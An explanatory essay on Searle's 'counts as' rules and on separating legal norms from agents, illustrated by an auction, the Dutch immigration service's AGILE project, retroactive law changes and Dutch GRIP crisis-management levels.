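# Keeping legal rules outside the agent: "counts as" rules and separate norm reasoners

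## Counts-as rules and the parts of the design

A counts-as rule gives one thing the standing of another. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid. The raised hand is a *brute fact* because someone who has never heard of auctions can still see and describe it. The bid is an *institutional fact* because bids exist only under a system of rules. A hand raised in a classroom is not a bid. The American philosopher John Searle gave such rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is the raised hand, Y is the bid and C is the auction.

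Some designers of artificial agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of goals) use rules of this form to keep the law outside the agent. They put the legal rules in a separate component, the *norm reasoner*, which takes in descriptions of events and returns institutional facts, such as that a bid stands or that a buyer owes money. The agent uses these facts to decide what to do and never handles the legal rules.

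Searle argued in *Social Ontology* (2006) that nothing in the physics or chemistry of a piece of paper makes it a twenty-dollar bill. It is money because people accept it as money, yet anyone who denies that it is a twenty-dollar bill is mistaken. In *What Is an Institution?* (2007), Searle calls the Y in his formula a status, which lets a person or an object do things that physical structure alone would not. Better sensors therefore help a machine detect institutional facts only up to a point. Even with a perfect image of a raised hand, the program needs a rule and a context to identify it as a bid.

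Counts-as rules also form chains. In the auction in de Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, calling out a number or typing it into a device counts as a bid, and the agent with the highest bid counts as the winner. A further rule obliges the winner to pay, and a money transfer counts as payment, which ends the obligation. Only the calling, the typing and the transfer are brute facts. De Brito and colleagues store what currently counts as what in a constitutive state, and who must do what in a separate normative state.

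### Constitutive and regulative rules

Searle called counts-as rules *constitutive* and contrasted them with *regulative* rules, which oblige, permit or prohibit an act. Table manners are regulative, since people would eat without them. The rules of chess are constitutive, since without them people could still move pieces around a board but would not be playing chess. Much of the law is constitutive too. Boella and van der Torre observe in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* that a large part of the legal code contains no obligations or prohibitions, only definitions that classify things as contracts, money, property or marriages.

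Their running example is a fenced field. A lawmaker could write a single regulative rule that nobody may enter a fenced field, or write two rules, a constitutive one (a fenced field counts as property) and a regulative one (nobody may enter property). Both versions produce the same violations in the same situations. Boella and van der Torre concede that the second version's greater length is a drawback, since every layer of legal categories adds rules.

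In return, the two-rule version gives the lawmaker another place to make changes. Suppose people should be free to walk across fields beside a river. With one rule, the lawmaker has to add an exception to the ban. With two, the lawmaker can leave the ban as it was and add a constitutive rule that riverside fields don't count as property. The lawmaker could instead leave those fields as property and permit people to enter them. These two solutions have different effects when another rule mentions property. If there is a tax on property owners, for example, the farmer by the river owes it for those fields only if they still count as property.

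Boella and van der Torre make the relation exact by describing the whole system of norms, as a metaphor, as if it were an agent *n*. Its regulative rules are its goals and its constitutive rules are its beliefs. Then

counts-as*ₙ*(*p*, *q* | *C*) holds if and only if *n* believes that *p* ∧ *C* has *q* as a consequence.

In many logics every statement follows from itself, so a fence would count as a fence, and a brute fact would appear among the legal categories. To prevent this, counts-as rules can be written in input/output logic, which treats a rule as a pair of an input and an output and need not include the principle *p* → *p*. The logic can still derive *a* → *z* from *a* → *x* and *x* → *z*, so a typed number that counts as a bid also counts as whatever a bid counts as. But the same arrow can represent different kinds of rule. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* distinguishes "bikes count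 as vehicles", which is a definition, from the rule that a raised hand counts as a bid, where raising the hand creates a new bid.

Counts-as rules also determine who can do what within an institution. In *Reasoning About Constitutive Norms in BDI Agents*, Criado, Argente and colleagues credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with bringing the counts-as relation into artificial intelligence in 1996. Jones and Sergot wrote *X* ⇒*ₛ* *Y* for "within institution *s*, the occurrence of *X* counts as *Y*", and used it to analyse *institutional power*, the capacity to create an institutional fact by an act. This power differs from physical ability, since a spectator who has not registered for the auction can raise a hand, but doing so does not count as a bid.

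Power also differs from permission. If a registered bidder's employer has forbidden her to go above $500, she can still bid $600, and the bid stands even if she gets into trouble at work. Artikis and Sergot therefore list power as a separate relation, alongside permission and obligation, when they specify systems whose agents come from competing parties. Lawmaking also depends on power. In King (2016), *Governing Governance*, a government's vote for a rule change counts as enacting that change if the existing rules give the government the power to make it.

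### The agent and the four steps

Many agents in this literature are *BDI agents*, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms come from human psychology, but here they refer to data in a program. Beliefs are stored statements about the world and the agent itself. Desires are states that the program should bring about, and a concrete desire is called a goal. Intentions are the plans the agent has committed to. In the common programming languages for such agents, the programmer writes a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When an event arrives, the interpreter finds the plans whose trigger matches, discards those whose condition does not follow from the current beliefs, selects one of the rest and runs it as an intention. For example, a bidding agent might have a plan with the trigger "the auctioneer asks for a price", the condition "I want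 this lot and the price is under my limit" and the single step "raise hand". Choosing goals and actions in this way is called *deliberation*.

The separated design has four steps between an event and the agent's action: observation, qualification, rule evaluation and deliberation. *Qualification* means deciding which institutional fact, if any, an observation counts as. The table shows one bid at each step.

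| Passage | Data | At the auction |
|---|---|---|
| Observation to qualification | A report of a brute fact, with the circumstances that fix the context | Agent 7 raised its hand at 14:32, while the auctioneer was asking $100 for lot 12 |
| Qualification to rule evaluation | An institutional fact | Agent 7 bid $100 for lot 12 |
| Rule evaluation to deliberation | Obligations, permissions, prohibitions, powers and violations | Agent 7, the winner, must pay $100 by Friday |
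| Deliberation to the world, and so to the next observation | An act | Agent 7 transfers $100 |

Evaluating rules requires a record of past events, because the status of an obligation depends on them. De Brito and colleagues adopt a model in which a norm names the agent it binds and five conditions: what activates the norm, what must hold while it is active, what ends it, what repairs a breach and the time limit for repair. For example, a norm against crossing red lights becomes active when an agent starts driving and ends when the agent stops driving. A driver who crosses a red light has to pay a fine before a set time. Each application of the norm to a particular agent is active, violated, deactivated (the norm has ended or the agent has repaired the breach) or failed (the time for repair has run out). The agent needs only the current status and its details, not the rule that produced them.

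Joining the constitutive state to the normative state raises questions that neither settles alone. De Brito and colleagues ask what should happen to a bidder's obligation when the agent stops being a bidder. They also ask whether an agent that must bid has to perform every act that counts as a bid or only one of them. A person would hardly notice the second question, but a program needs an answer to it before it can report a violation.

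Before it acts, an agent may also query the component that holds the norms to find out whether an act is permitted or what it would count as. In *A Modular Architecture for Integrating Normative Advisors in MAS* (2022), the agent sends this component queries and reports of events, and the component sends back answers and notices of new duties. The two sides need a *shared vocabulary*, a set of terms such as "bid" and "payment due" that both programs can process.

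The same architecture leaves the designer to decide where qualification happens. The agent's own script can classify a bank transfer as a payment, or the norm reasoner can do it with a counts-as rule. If the script does it, the agent again contains some of the law. Either way, the classification can be much harder than at an auction, because many legal terms have *open texture*, meaning that nobody has settled in advance whether they apply to certain cases.

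### Obligations inside the agent

The older and more obvious approach is to program the agent to obey legal rules. For example, a buying agent at an auction might have a plan to transfer the price to the seller within seven days if it made the last bid before the hammer fell. That plan contains legal rules that determine who wins, what discharges the debt and how long the buyer has to pay.

If the deadline drops to three days and bids by telephone become valid, a programmer has to find every plan that assumes seven days or a raised hand, rewrite it, test the agent again and install the new version wherever the old one was running. The plans don't mark which parts are law, so the programmer also has to work out whether "within seven days" is a legal limit, the owner's preference for holding on to the money until the last moment, or both. In the separated design, the plan would be to make each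 payment before its deadline, which the agent would receive as data.

*A Modular Architecture for Integrating Normative Advisors in MAS* criticises the many agent designs that add obligations to the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with fixed rules for resolving conflicts among them. It argues that fitting every relevant source of norms and every conflict rule into each agent is typically not feasible in a real system. The paper offers no measured comparison, but the claim is plausible for an agent that must follow a contract, a national statute and a platform's terms of use at once.

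Criado and colleagues take a middle position by writing the norms out explicitly but keeping them in the agent, as a fourth set beside beliefs, desires and intentions. Each norm consists of a brute fact, an institutional fact and a context. In their example about driving, the brute fact is a vehicle's speed, the institutional fact is a driving offence, and the context is that the vehicle is in a town and travelling at more than 50 km/h. If the limit fell to 30 km/h, a programmer would change one number in one norm and leave the plans alone. So part of what people hope to gain by moving the rules out of the agent comes from writing them as explicit rules, even if they stay inside it.

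Criado and colleagues also have reasons for keeping counts-as rules inside the agent. An agent that does not want to bid needs to know in advance that raising its arm would count as bidding. It is also uncertain about its surroundings, so their agent gives each belief a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. An external reasoner can meet the first need if it accepts hypothetical questions. The second is harder to meet. Unless the shared vocabulary can express uncertainty, the agent has to report "the hand went up" as a plain fact, and its degree of certainty is lost.

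### The two claims

Advocates of separation expect it to make legal updating easier. Boella and van der Torre give the basic argument: a state can introduce a new banknote or a new kind of marriage without changing the regulative rules about money or marriage, because those rules refer only to the category. This argument is about two sorts of legal rule and would hold even if no computer were involved. The design extends it to the agent, which perhaps doesn't need to know how any of the rules work as long as it receives conclusions in terms for which it has plans, but this extension needs separate evidence.

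The other claimed benefit is better accountability. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, use the word "normware" for computational artifacts that specify norms, and connect them with the trustworthiness of AI systems. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that an agent's goals and norms merge when a single function, often a neural network, maps its internal state straight to an action. They say nobody can then inspect the grounds of a decision, and the people it affects have no clear point at which to challenge it. They write mainly about ethics but extend the point to law. They base their argument on the agent's structure, illustrate it with an imagined AI therapist, and leave fuller empirical tests for later.

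The auction illustrates *traceability*, the ability to follow a decision back to its rule and its facts. Suppose the owner of agent 7 disputes the $100. An auditor can trace the transfer back to the obligation, then to the rule that winners pay, then to the winning bid and the hand that went up at 14:32. The owner can object at any of these links, for example by arguing that the agent was only signalling to another agent across the room. The record would not show why agent 7 wanted lot 12, because that reason lies in the agent's deliberation, which may be as opaque as before.

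The claim about updating is easier to check against working systems, provided that "a change of law" is clearly defined. A legislature may change a number, add to the list of acts that count as payment, create a new category, or attach a duty to a fact that nobody has yet recorded. Each of these changes affects a different one of the four steps, so any such system should be checked for which changes of law require no change to the agent.

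## Dutch immigration administration: which changes of law reach the system

The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) decides about 250,000 applications for residence or citizenship a year. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the IND has handled all foreigners' applications through one software system, INDiGO, since early 2013. When immigration law changes, the IND may need new software, forms and staff instructions, or may be able to carry on as before.

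The AGILE research project looked for a way to tell these situations apart. It started in 2008 with money from the Dutch research council, and its researchers at the University of Amsterdam worked with a tax administration and an immigration administration. In this case the organisation, with its staff, forms and software, takes the agent's place, and the researchers did not build an agent to decide applications. The question is how much of the organisation has to change when the law changes.

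### Three layers

Van Engers, van de Ven and Boer (2010) distinguish three layers in *AGILE – an Adaptive Systems Approach to the Legislative Chain*. The *sources of law* are texts such as statutes and decrees. *Institutional reality* consists of what those texts create, including permits, duties and legal powers. The *implementation* is what an organisation does in brute reality to make the institutions work. For example, a statute creates the residence permit as an institution, and an agency implements it by issuing a document that counts as a permit.

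The text and the institution need separate layers because either can change without the other. A legislature can rewrite an act without changing anyone's rights, and a court can change people's rights by interpreting the existing wording differently.

Counts-as rules connect the implementation to the institutions. Some have a basis in the law, while others rest only on what an organisation knows about its field. Van Engers and colleagues also distinguish requirements from indicators. A *requirement* is a necessary condition for an institutional fact. An *indicator* is a *defeasible rule* for inferring the institutional fact, so an official can draw the conclusion unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.

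### Six kinds of change

The table sorts changes by the layers they affect. The education and passport examples come from van Engers and colleagues, and the two court rulings are hypothetical.

| Example | Text of the law | Institutional reality | Must the implementation change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decree requires knowledge migrants to prove their education | Changes | Changes | Yes |
| A statute replaces "valid passport" with "identified" | Changes | Changes | No |
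| Parliament writes the IND's existing practice into a statute | Changes | Stays the same | No |
| A court rejects diplomas that the IND has been accepting | Stays the same | Changes | Yes |
| A court rules that a passport is not the only proof of identity | Stays the same | Changes | No |
| The IND rearranges a form after complaints from its staff | Stays the same | Stays the same | No, the IND chooses to change it |

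Even when parliament only writes down what the IND already does, any record of the practice's legal basis has to be updated, because the practice now rests on an article of a statute instead of a court ruling or habit. A new court ruling also makes the record out of date. The project's methodology report, also titled *AGILE*, uses case law and experts' knowledge of critical incidents as sources for redesign.

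The new text alone does not show whether the implementation has to change, because that depends on what the organisation was already doing. If the IND had always asked knowledge migrants for a diploma, it could have met the new education requirement without changing anything. Van Engers and colleagues do not count how many real changes fell into each row, so their scheme does not show that the harmless kinds are common.

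A change can also reach people outside the organisation that first has to deal with it (van Engers and Boer, 2011). To anticipate this, *Knowledge about Implementation of the Law* (Boer and van Engers, 2011) models the people and organisations involved as BDI agents and keeps the law separate from expectations about how they will behave. Dutch law obliges a seller to deliver, but it doesn't settle what a buyer will do if nothing arrives. Most buyers would complain, but in some money-laundering schemes neither side wants the goods delivered, so the tax administration has to check. Tax evaders also adapt when the law changes, so an organisation can update its legal rules correctly and still have outdated expectations.

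### A diploma and a passport

In 2008 the Netherlands changed the decree that implements its Employment of Foreigners Act. Knowledge migrants, a category of skilled workers, now had to prove a high level of education as well as meet the earlier conditions. Organisations that worked with the decree had to add an education check to their systems, but could decide how to do so.

A diploma check affects every step between an application and a decision. The form needs a place for the diploma. Someone has to decide which documents from which countries count as proof, and the rule for granting the permit needs a new condition. The procedure also needs a step for contacting applicants who forgot to send their diploma. With a separate norm reasoner, an engineer could add the condition in one place, but the reasoner would need a fact that no other part of the system supplies.

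Suppose the law stops requiring a valid passport and requires only that a migrant be identified. Van Engers and colleagues suggest that the organisation may keep its passport check as a fast track and send everyone without a valid passport to a fully manual appeal procedure. The passport is then an indicator of identification instead of a requirement. Anyone who shows one still counts as identified, so the software still handles those applicants correctly.

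The software still requires a passport although the law no longer does, which is tolerable only because officials can correct the result on appeal. An applicant with other good proof of identity has as strong a claim as one with a passport, but has to go through the slower appeal process. If the software refuses that applicant for lack of a passport, the refusal now results from the organisation's choice of procedure, not from a legal rule. The organisation can therefore leave the software unchanged if it has enough staff to handle the appeals, but this puts some of the burden on applicants.

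### Rules that mirror the statute

To find out what a new law affects, an organisation needs to know which article each of its rules came from. Van Engers and colleagues link each item to its counterparts on the neighbouring layers and use MetaLex, an open XML format for legal texts, to connect rules to their sources. An engineer can follow these links from a rule back to its source text, or from an amended article to the checks that depend on it.

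These links are less useful if one rule mixes material from several articles. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, therefore recommend *isomorphism*, meaning that each item in the system derives from one self-contained unit of the source text. One section of an act may produce several rules, but no rule may combine several sections. When a section changes, an engineer can rewrite its rules without affecting the others.

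Bench-Capon and Gordon, in *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, give the example of an act that defines pensionable age in section 63 and uses the term in many other sections. A programmer could copy the definition into every rule that needs it, but would then have to find and change all the copies if the government set the same age for men and women. If the definition has its own rule and the other rules refer to it, one change is enough.

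Bench-Capon and Coenen tried their method on a system for compensation claims against British Coal, the state mining company. Their software linked the text of the Mines and Quarries Act 1954 to structured notes, the notes to formal rules, and the rules to the code that runs. Section 86 of the act requires mine owners and managers to keep buildings on the surface of a mine in safe condition. This section became one formal rule, which a compiler turned into four clauses.

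However, this example falls short of the principle. The rule labelled "Section 86" also tests whether the building is a workplace and, if so, whether it complies with the workplace regulations, which come from section 87. If Parliament repealed section 87, an engineer would have to edit the rule for section 86 too. Even people who set out to mirror a statute can find it hard to keep its sections separate when the program has to give a single answer about compliance.

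The pilot version took six person-months, although two of its three developers had never built a legal system. Bench-Capon and Coenen add that a single case proves nothing and that only extensive empirical work could settle whether isomorphism has the advantages they expect. In 2009 Bench-Capon and Gordon called the software-engineering benefits "clear and proven" but cited no measurements.

Marek Sergot objected to the whole approach because legislatures often amend an act so many times that its structure no longer fits the subject, and a system that copies the act will be just as poorly organised. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that the next amendment will change that same poorly organised text, so an engineer who has reorganised the rules would have to work out afresh where the amendment belongs. This is a good answer when an act changes often, but a weaker one when it hardly changes.

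Officials may also know the law mainly through a manual. In that case, Bench-Capon and Coenen would have the system mirror the manual, but no one could then update the system until the manual was revised.

An engineer who copies the structure of a statute still has some choices to make. Bench-Capon and Gordon encoded five provisions of German family support law in three ways, each time writing a separate rule for every provision. Under that law, relatives in direct line must support each other, but someone who can't afford it is exempt. In their example, Gertrude is needy and her relative Max lacks the means to help. In one version, Max must pay under one rule and need not pay under another. Because these rules conflict, the program can establish neither conclusion under Bench-Capon and Gordon's standard of proof. In another version, Max's lack of means stops the general duty from applying,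 so no conflict arises.

The choice also affects procedure. Bench-Capon and Gordon suggest that the version with conflicting rules fits an office that tells every relative that they have a duty and then waits for appeals. A mixed version would let clerks check need and income routinely, while leaving claims of immoral behaviour or undue hardship to a more careful hearing. An engineer who adds a new exception has to make the same choice, and the text of the amendment may not settle it.

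### The cost of a change

At British Coal, such a system might have faced as many as 100 changes a year, of which at most 20 were new legislation. Bench-Capon and Coenen report 10 to 20 court judgments a year in the company's own cases and 5 relevant ones about other employers. The company also expected up to 20 new statutory instruments (legislation made by ministers), 10 technical instructions, 10 to 15 policy decisions, and 30 changes from other sources such as medical opinion, for example when doctors accept that a substance can cause dermatitis. Most changes were small, but they arrived unpredictably, and an annual update would not have been enough. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, also from 1992, Bench-Capon and Coenen say that difficulty adapting to irregular amendments had limited the practical use of legal systems.

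A search found no published figure for how much a single change of law costs to implement in INDiGO or how long it takes. The known figures are for building the system. Computable's *Extra inhuur Indigo kost IND 24 miljoen euro* (2012) puts the original budget at €68 million and the 2011 budget at about €126 million. The responsible minister blamed management more than technology. Some of the development costs came from extra requirements for a new asylum procedure, so rule changes were already expensive before the system was fully in use. Boer and van Engers warn more generally that money spent on making an organisation efficient is wasted if the law changes sooner than expected.

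Updating software is only part of the work of implementing a change of law. Boer and van Engers, introducing the project in *AGILE: From Source of Law to Business Process Specification*, listed business processes, services, databases, applications, forms and staff training among the things that a change of law can affect. The IND's *Impactanalyse Wet modernisering elektronisch bestuurlijk verkeer* (2024) is 83 pages long and covers the effects of one act about electronic communication with public bodies. None of this shows whether separating the rules saves money, which would require comparing similar legal changes in systems with and without separate rules.

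The Netherlands recently abolished the penalty that the IND owed applicants when it decided too late, which created a good deal of work beyond changing the rule itself. In instruction IB 2025/16, the IND told its staff that it would block certain steps in INDiGO and add warnings to the system, its decisions and its forms to prevent mistaken payments. Staff also had to stop sending claim forms in cases covered by the new law, and they could withdraw and correct a mistaken decision.

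### Old versions and retroactive law

The abolition of the penalty covered, among others, cases in which the decision deadline had not yet passed when the new law took effect. To apply the law, an official or a program therefore has to know when it took effect and the deadline in each case. Old rules remain necessary after a change because some cases still fall under them, and because a court may have to review a decision years after the IND made it under earlier law. If an engineer has overwritten the old rule, the system can no longer reproduce or explain the decision.

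Retroactive changes are harder to handle, since they alter which rules applied in the past. King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016), treat a change of law as an institutional fact that itself needs a counts-as rule. They write the change as an event

mod(*op*, *id*, *t*),

where *op* activates or deactivates a rule, *id* identifies the rule and *t* is the time from which the change applies, which may lie in the past.

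In the simplest example, Ada and Bertrand form a government and can change rules together as long as neither is a criminal. They pass a rule that anyone found guilty becomes a criminal, and then Bertrand is found guilty. Their vote to repeal the rule has no effect, because the rule has made Bertrand a criminal and the two can no longer change the law.

The model keeps two timelines, one for events and one for versions of the law. Each successful change to the law creates a new version. For every version, the model starts from the same initial state and replays the recorded events under that version's rules. It can therefore give people's duties last year under either the law as it stood then or the law as it stands now.

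King and colleagues apply this to a simplified British tax dispute. A UK resident, who belongs to a Jersey business partnership throughout, owes tax under a rule that covers partnerships at home and abroad. After a court case, the government limits the rule to UK partnerships from the beginning, so under the new version the resident never owed the tax. It then brings foreign partnerships back under the rule without imposing new duties for the past, and the resident owes tax when the next tax year starts. Finally, it restores the original rule from the beginning, and the first year's tax becomes due again.

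A second run adds a limit based on the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars retroactive criminal laws. The government's vote now counts as a change only if the following condition holds, where *o* is the duty to pay tax:

PaS(P → (PrV(¬*o*) → ¬*o*)).

PaS means "in all past states", P means that the new version is rewriting the past, and PrV refers to the same moment in the previous version. In words, if someone had no duty to pay at some past moment under the previous version, the new version may not create one for that moment. (The convention's ban concerns criminal offences, so treating a tax duty in this way is a simplification.)

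With this limit in place, the government's last step, removing the current tax rule and restoring the original one, only half succeeds. The removal takes effect because it creates no new duty for the past, but the restoration fails. No tax rule is left, so the resident no longer owes even the second year's tax. A government that replaces a rule presumably wants both changes or neither, but the model evaluates them as separate events. An agent that relied on such a norm reasoner would get a result that is correct under the model but that no lawmaker intended.

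Retroactive changes can also undo one another. In another example, a parliament requires people who build fences to paint them white, and someone builds a fence. A monarch then cancels the rule retroactively, which removes the duty to paint. Parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules, so the decree no longer counts as a change of law and the duty returns. An agent that dropped its painting plan after the decree would have to resume it.

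King and colleagues work out these cases on paper and leave the implementation for later. Running their model on real cases would require a record of the original events, since a stored list of past conclusions could not be replayed under new rules. Even a complete record of past applications might lack facts that a new rule depends on. If the Netherlands had applied its 2008 education requirement to earlier knowledge migrants, the IND would have had to find out what diplomas they had before replaying their applications under the new rule.

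## Dutch crisis procedures: the same act in changing contexts

During an emergency, different rules can start to apply within minutes, even though nobody has amended anything. *Making Norms Concrete* (2010), by Huib Aldewereld, Sergio Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, gives an example from Dutch crisis management, in which an officer has a duty to keep a superior informed. Saying "ok" to the superior fulfils that duty in a small incident, but in a large one a bare "ok" no longer counts as informing the superior, so an officer who says only that can be in breach.

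The duty is the same in both incidents, and only the context (the C in Searle's formula) differs. The Dutch emergency services have an official scale for this context.

### The GRIP levels

The scale is called GRIP, short for *Gecoördineerde Regionale Incidentbestrijdingsprocedure*, or coordinated regional incident response procedure. It originated in Rotterdam in the 1990s, according to *Basisinformatie regionale crisisbeheersing*, a guide from NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety. The Netherlands has 25 safety regions, in which the fire service, police, medical services and municipalities work together. GRIP is part of each region's own crisis plan rather than a statute, and the details vary. A national guideline from 2013 distinguishes five levels, while *Making Norms Concrete* still used four.

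VRBN's *Gecoördineerde Regionale Incidentbestrijdingsprocedure (GRIP) en Opschaling* lists who may raise the response to each level in one region, Brabant-Noord.

| Level | Reason for it | Who may declare it in Brabant-Noord |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP-1 | The services need joint coordination, and a team at the scene can oversee the work | The control-room coordinator, duty officers, the leader of the on-scene team, the regional operational leader |
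| GRIP-2 | A team at the scene cannot oversee everything, or there is no clear scene | The control-room coordinator, the commanders of the services, the leader of the on-scene team, the regional operational leader |
| GRIP-3 | A mayor needs a policy team's support with administrative decisions | The mayor |
| GRIP-4 | The emergency exceeds, or threatens to exceed, one mayor's authority | The chair of the safety region |
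| GRIP-5 | The emergency involves several regions | The chairs of those regions, by agreement |

The GRIP numbers are only a rough guide to severity. They mainly show where coordination happens and when administrators need to be involved. A response can go straight to GRIP-3. VNOG's *GRIP-structuur* (2023), a document from another safety region, says that GRIP also governs how responders share information and report, so the officer's "ok" is a plausible example.

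### Three readings of "counts as"

A program that permanently stores the rule "saying ok is a way of informing" gets the large incident wrong. *Engineering social reality with inheritance relations* (Aldewereld, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2009) had already criticised existing implementations for treating counts-as relations as static classifications.

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008) lay the logical groundwork in *The many faces of counts-as*. They treat every counts-as statement as a classification and distinguish three meanings it can have. They use modal logic, treating a context as a set of possible situations. In a simplified notation, □ᶜ(*x* → *y*) means that in every situation in context *c*, if *x* holds then *y* holds. □ᵘ(*x* → *y*) means that this is true in every possible situation.

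If a region's crisis plan has a rule that any event threatening many lives counts as a disaster, a fire that has trapped hundreds of people counts as one.

| Reading | Condition | Example under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Classificatory | □ᶜ(*x* → *y*) | The fire counts as a threat to many lives |
| Proper classificatory | □ᶜ(*x* → *y*) ∧ ¬□ᵘ(*x* → *y*) | The fire counts as a disaster |
| Constitutive | *x* → *y* is one of the rules that define *c*, and ¬□ᵘ(*x* → *y*) | A threat to many lives counts as a disaster |

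The classificatory example does not depend on the plan, because a fire that traps hundreds of people threatens many lives whatever any plan says. The fire is a disaster, in the sense that triggers official duties, only because of the plan. An insurance contract might define the word differently. The plan has no rule about fires, but the fire counts as a disaster under its one rule about threats to life because it threatens many lives.

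A lawmaker can enact or repeal only the constitutive rule. If an engineer had also stored "a fire that traps hundreds of people counts as a disaster" as a separate entry, that entry would remain after the rule was repealed, and the system would keep classifying such fires as disasters. It is safer to store only the constitutive rules and let the program derive the rest.

The readings also differ in whether counts-as statements form chains. Within one context, classificatory statements always do, since □ᶜ(*x* → *y*) and □ᶜ(*y* → *z*) together imply □ᶜ(*x* → *z*). Constitutive statements need not, because a conclusion that follows from two rules of the plan is not itself a rule of the plan. Proper classificatory statements can also fail to chain. Suppose a plan makes every GRIP-3 incident a "policy incident" and every policy incident a GRIP-3 incident. Chaining the two implies that a GRIP-3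 incident counts as a GRIP-3 incident, which is true everywhere and therefore fails the condition ¬□ᵘ. In practice, though, chains break mostly because their links belong to different contexts.

### From a word to a fulfilled duty

*Making Norms Concrete* uses counts-as twice. An event first counts as an institutional fact, and the institutional fact then counts as fulfilling or violating a norm. For the officer, with *a* as the context of a small incident and *b* as the context in which the officer owes this superior information, the two links are

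□ᵃ(says ok → informs) and □ᵇ(informs → fulfils the duty).

Together they show that saying "ok" fulfils the duty in situations that belong to both *a* and *b*, but not whether it does in situations that belong to only one.

The two contexts can change separately. If the incident grows, the officer must still inform the superior, but saying "ok" no longer does so. If another commander takes over while the incident stays small, "ok" still informs the old superior, but the officer must now inform the new commander. A single rule that "saying ok fulfils the duty to inform" would be wrong in both cases, and a programmer would have to add conditions to it about both the size of the incident and the chain of command.

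Using a single step also requires more rules. Suppose ten acts can count as informing, depending on the level, and six norms mention informing. With two steps, the programmer writes ten rules for the acts and six for the norms. With one step, the programmer needs sixty rules, because each act must be linked to each norm. The single step also loses information that an auditor would want. A record that the officer breached the duty does not show whether the officer kept silent or said too little for that level.

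A programmer could safely merge the two steps in a system whose contexts never change or always change together. An auction house with one set of rules might be such a system, but in a crisis organisation contexts do change, and not always together.

### Contexts in a rule engine

The 2010 paper implements the scheme in a production-rule engine, which keeps a list of current facts and a set of if-then rules. When the facts match a rule's conditions, the engine carries out the rule's action. This often adds a new fact, which may match further rules.

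A programmer can store the counts-as statements as facts in the list, each with three fields for X, Y and C. A single general rule then adds Y if X has happened, the list contains "X counts as Y in C", and C is active. For the officer, the engine finds the utterance, the statement "ok counts as informing in GRIP-1" and the fact that GRIP-1 is active, and adds "the officer has informed the superior". A second general rule compares this fact with the officer's duties. When someone raises the level, the engine replaces "GRIP-1 is active" with "GRIP-2 is active", so the next "ok" has no effect even though the rules have not changed.

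Several levels may share a counts-as statement. Copying it into each level causes the same problem as the copied definitions of pensionable age in Bench-Capon and Gordon's example. Storing it once, with a list of the contexts in which it holds, avoids this problem.

Contexts can be nested, as GRIP-2 in Brabant-Noord is nested in that region's crisis plan. The engine can store this link and treat the plan as active whenever one of its levels is active. This agrees with the logic, because every situation in the inner context also belongs to the outer one. Whatever holds throughout the outer context therefore holds in the inner one.

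The officer's case shows a drawback of this kind of inheritance. If an engineer stores "ok counts as informing" at the level of the whole plan because it is usually true, the statement also holds in GRIP-3, and nothing stored under GRIP-3 can cancel it. The engineer has to attach the statement only to the levels where it is true, or make it a defeasible rule.

A plain implication also does not refer to time, so it does not capture the difference that *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* draws between classifying something and creating a new fact. A rule engine needs some way to distinguish the two before it deletes any facts when the GRIP level changes. A report that an officer gave at GRIP-1 should presumably remain a report after the move to GRIP-2, whereas the classification of a zone as safe may have to be removed at once.

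### An evacuation with Situated Artificial Institutions

A later model, the Situated Artificial Institution (SAI), builds this distinction into its rules. *Situated artificial institutions* lists the model's aims as stability, consistency and flexibility. Norms should remain stable when the environment changes, their abstract terms should stay coherent with that environment, and different kinds of norms should share one interpretation of it. De Brito and colleagues' auction also uses SAI.

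*Supporting flexible regulation of crisis management by means of situated artificial institution* (De Brito, Thévin and colleagues, 2016) applies "counts as" rules to an evacuation. The example is invented and has two phases, preventive and emergency, instead of the Dutch GRIP levels. Participants work at networked tables that detect tagged objects. If the mayor puts a "launch" object at coordinates (1, 2), this counts as ordering the evacuation of the downtown. The same act counts as carrying out the evacuation if a firefighter does it, and as supporting the evacuation if a member of the support cell does it.

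Under each constitutive rule ⟨*x*, *y*, *t*, *m*⟩, *x* counts as *y* once event *t* has happened and while condition *m* holds. The designer must also declare whether *y* is an event, a state or a role for an agent. An institutional event exists only at the moment the underlying event occurs, while an institutional state normally lasts as long as the underlying property and condition *m* both hold. De Brito and colleagues criticise Aldewereld's approach for leaving the type of *y* open, arguing that it lets a designer state that something counts as an evacuation without making clear whether an evacuation is an event, an agent or something else.

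The norms refer only to institutional facts. The mayor must order the evacuation of "secure" zones, meaning zones safe enough for helpers without professional training, and must not order the evacuation of insecure ones. Firefighters must evacuate insecure zones and must not evacuate secure ones. When a zone moves from the preventive to the emergency phase, it counts as insecure instead of secure. The mayor must then not order its evacuation, and the firefighters must evacuate it, though no one has edited a norm or a constitutive rule.

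Problems arise when the participants disagree about what a secure zone is. The mayor regards a zone in the preventive phase as secure if it has few enough inhabitants. The firefighters look at electrical risk and ignore the number of inhabitants. Suppose a downtown in the preventive phase has 1,000 inhabitants and no electrical risk. The firefighters consider it secure and leave it to the mayor, while the mayor considers it insecure and leaves it to the firefighters, so nobody evacuates it.

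De Brito and colleagues resolve the disagreement by replacing the two definitions with one that binds everybody. A zone in the preventive phase counts as secure if it poses no electrical risk and either has at most 500 inhabitants or already counts as secure. But under their published rules, nobody has a duty to evacuate the downtown. It has 1,000 inhabitants from the start, so it doesn't count as secure. It doesn't count as insecure either, because the rules make a zone insecure only in the emergency phase or if there is an electrical risk. As a result, none of the norms about the mayor and the firefighters applies.

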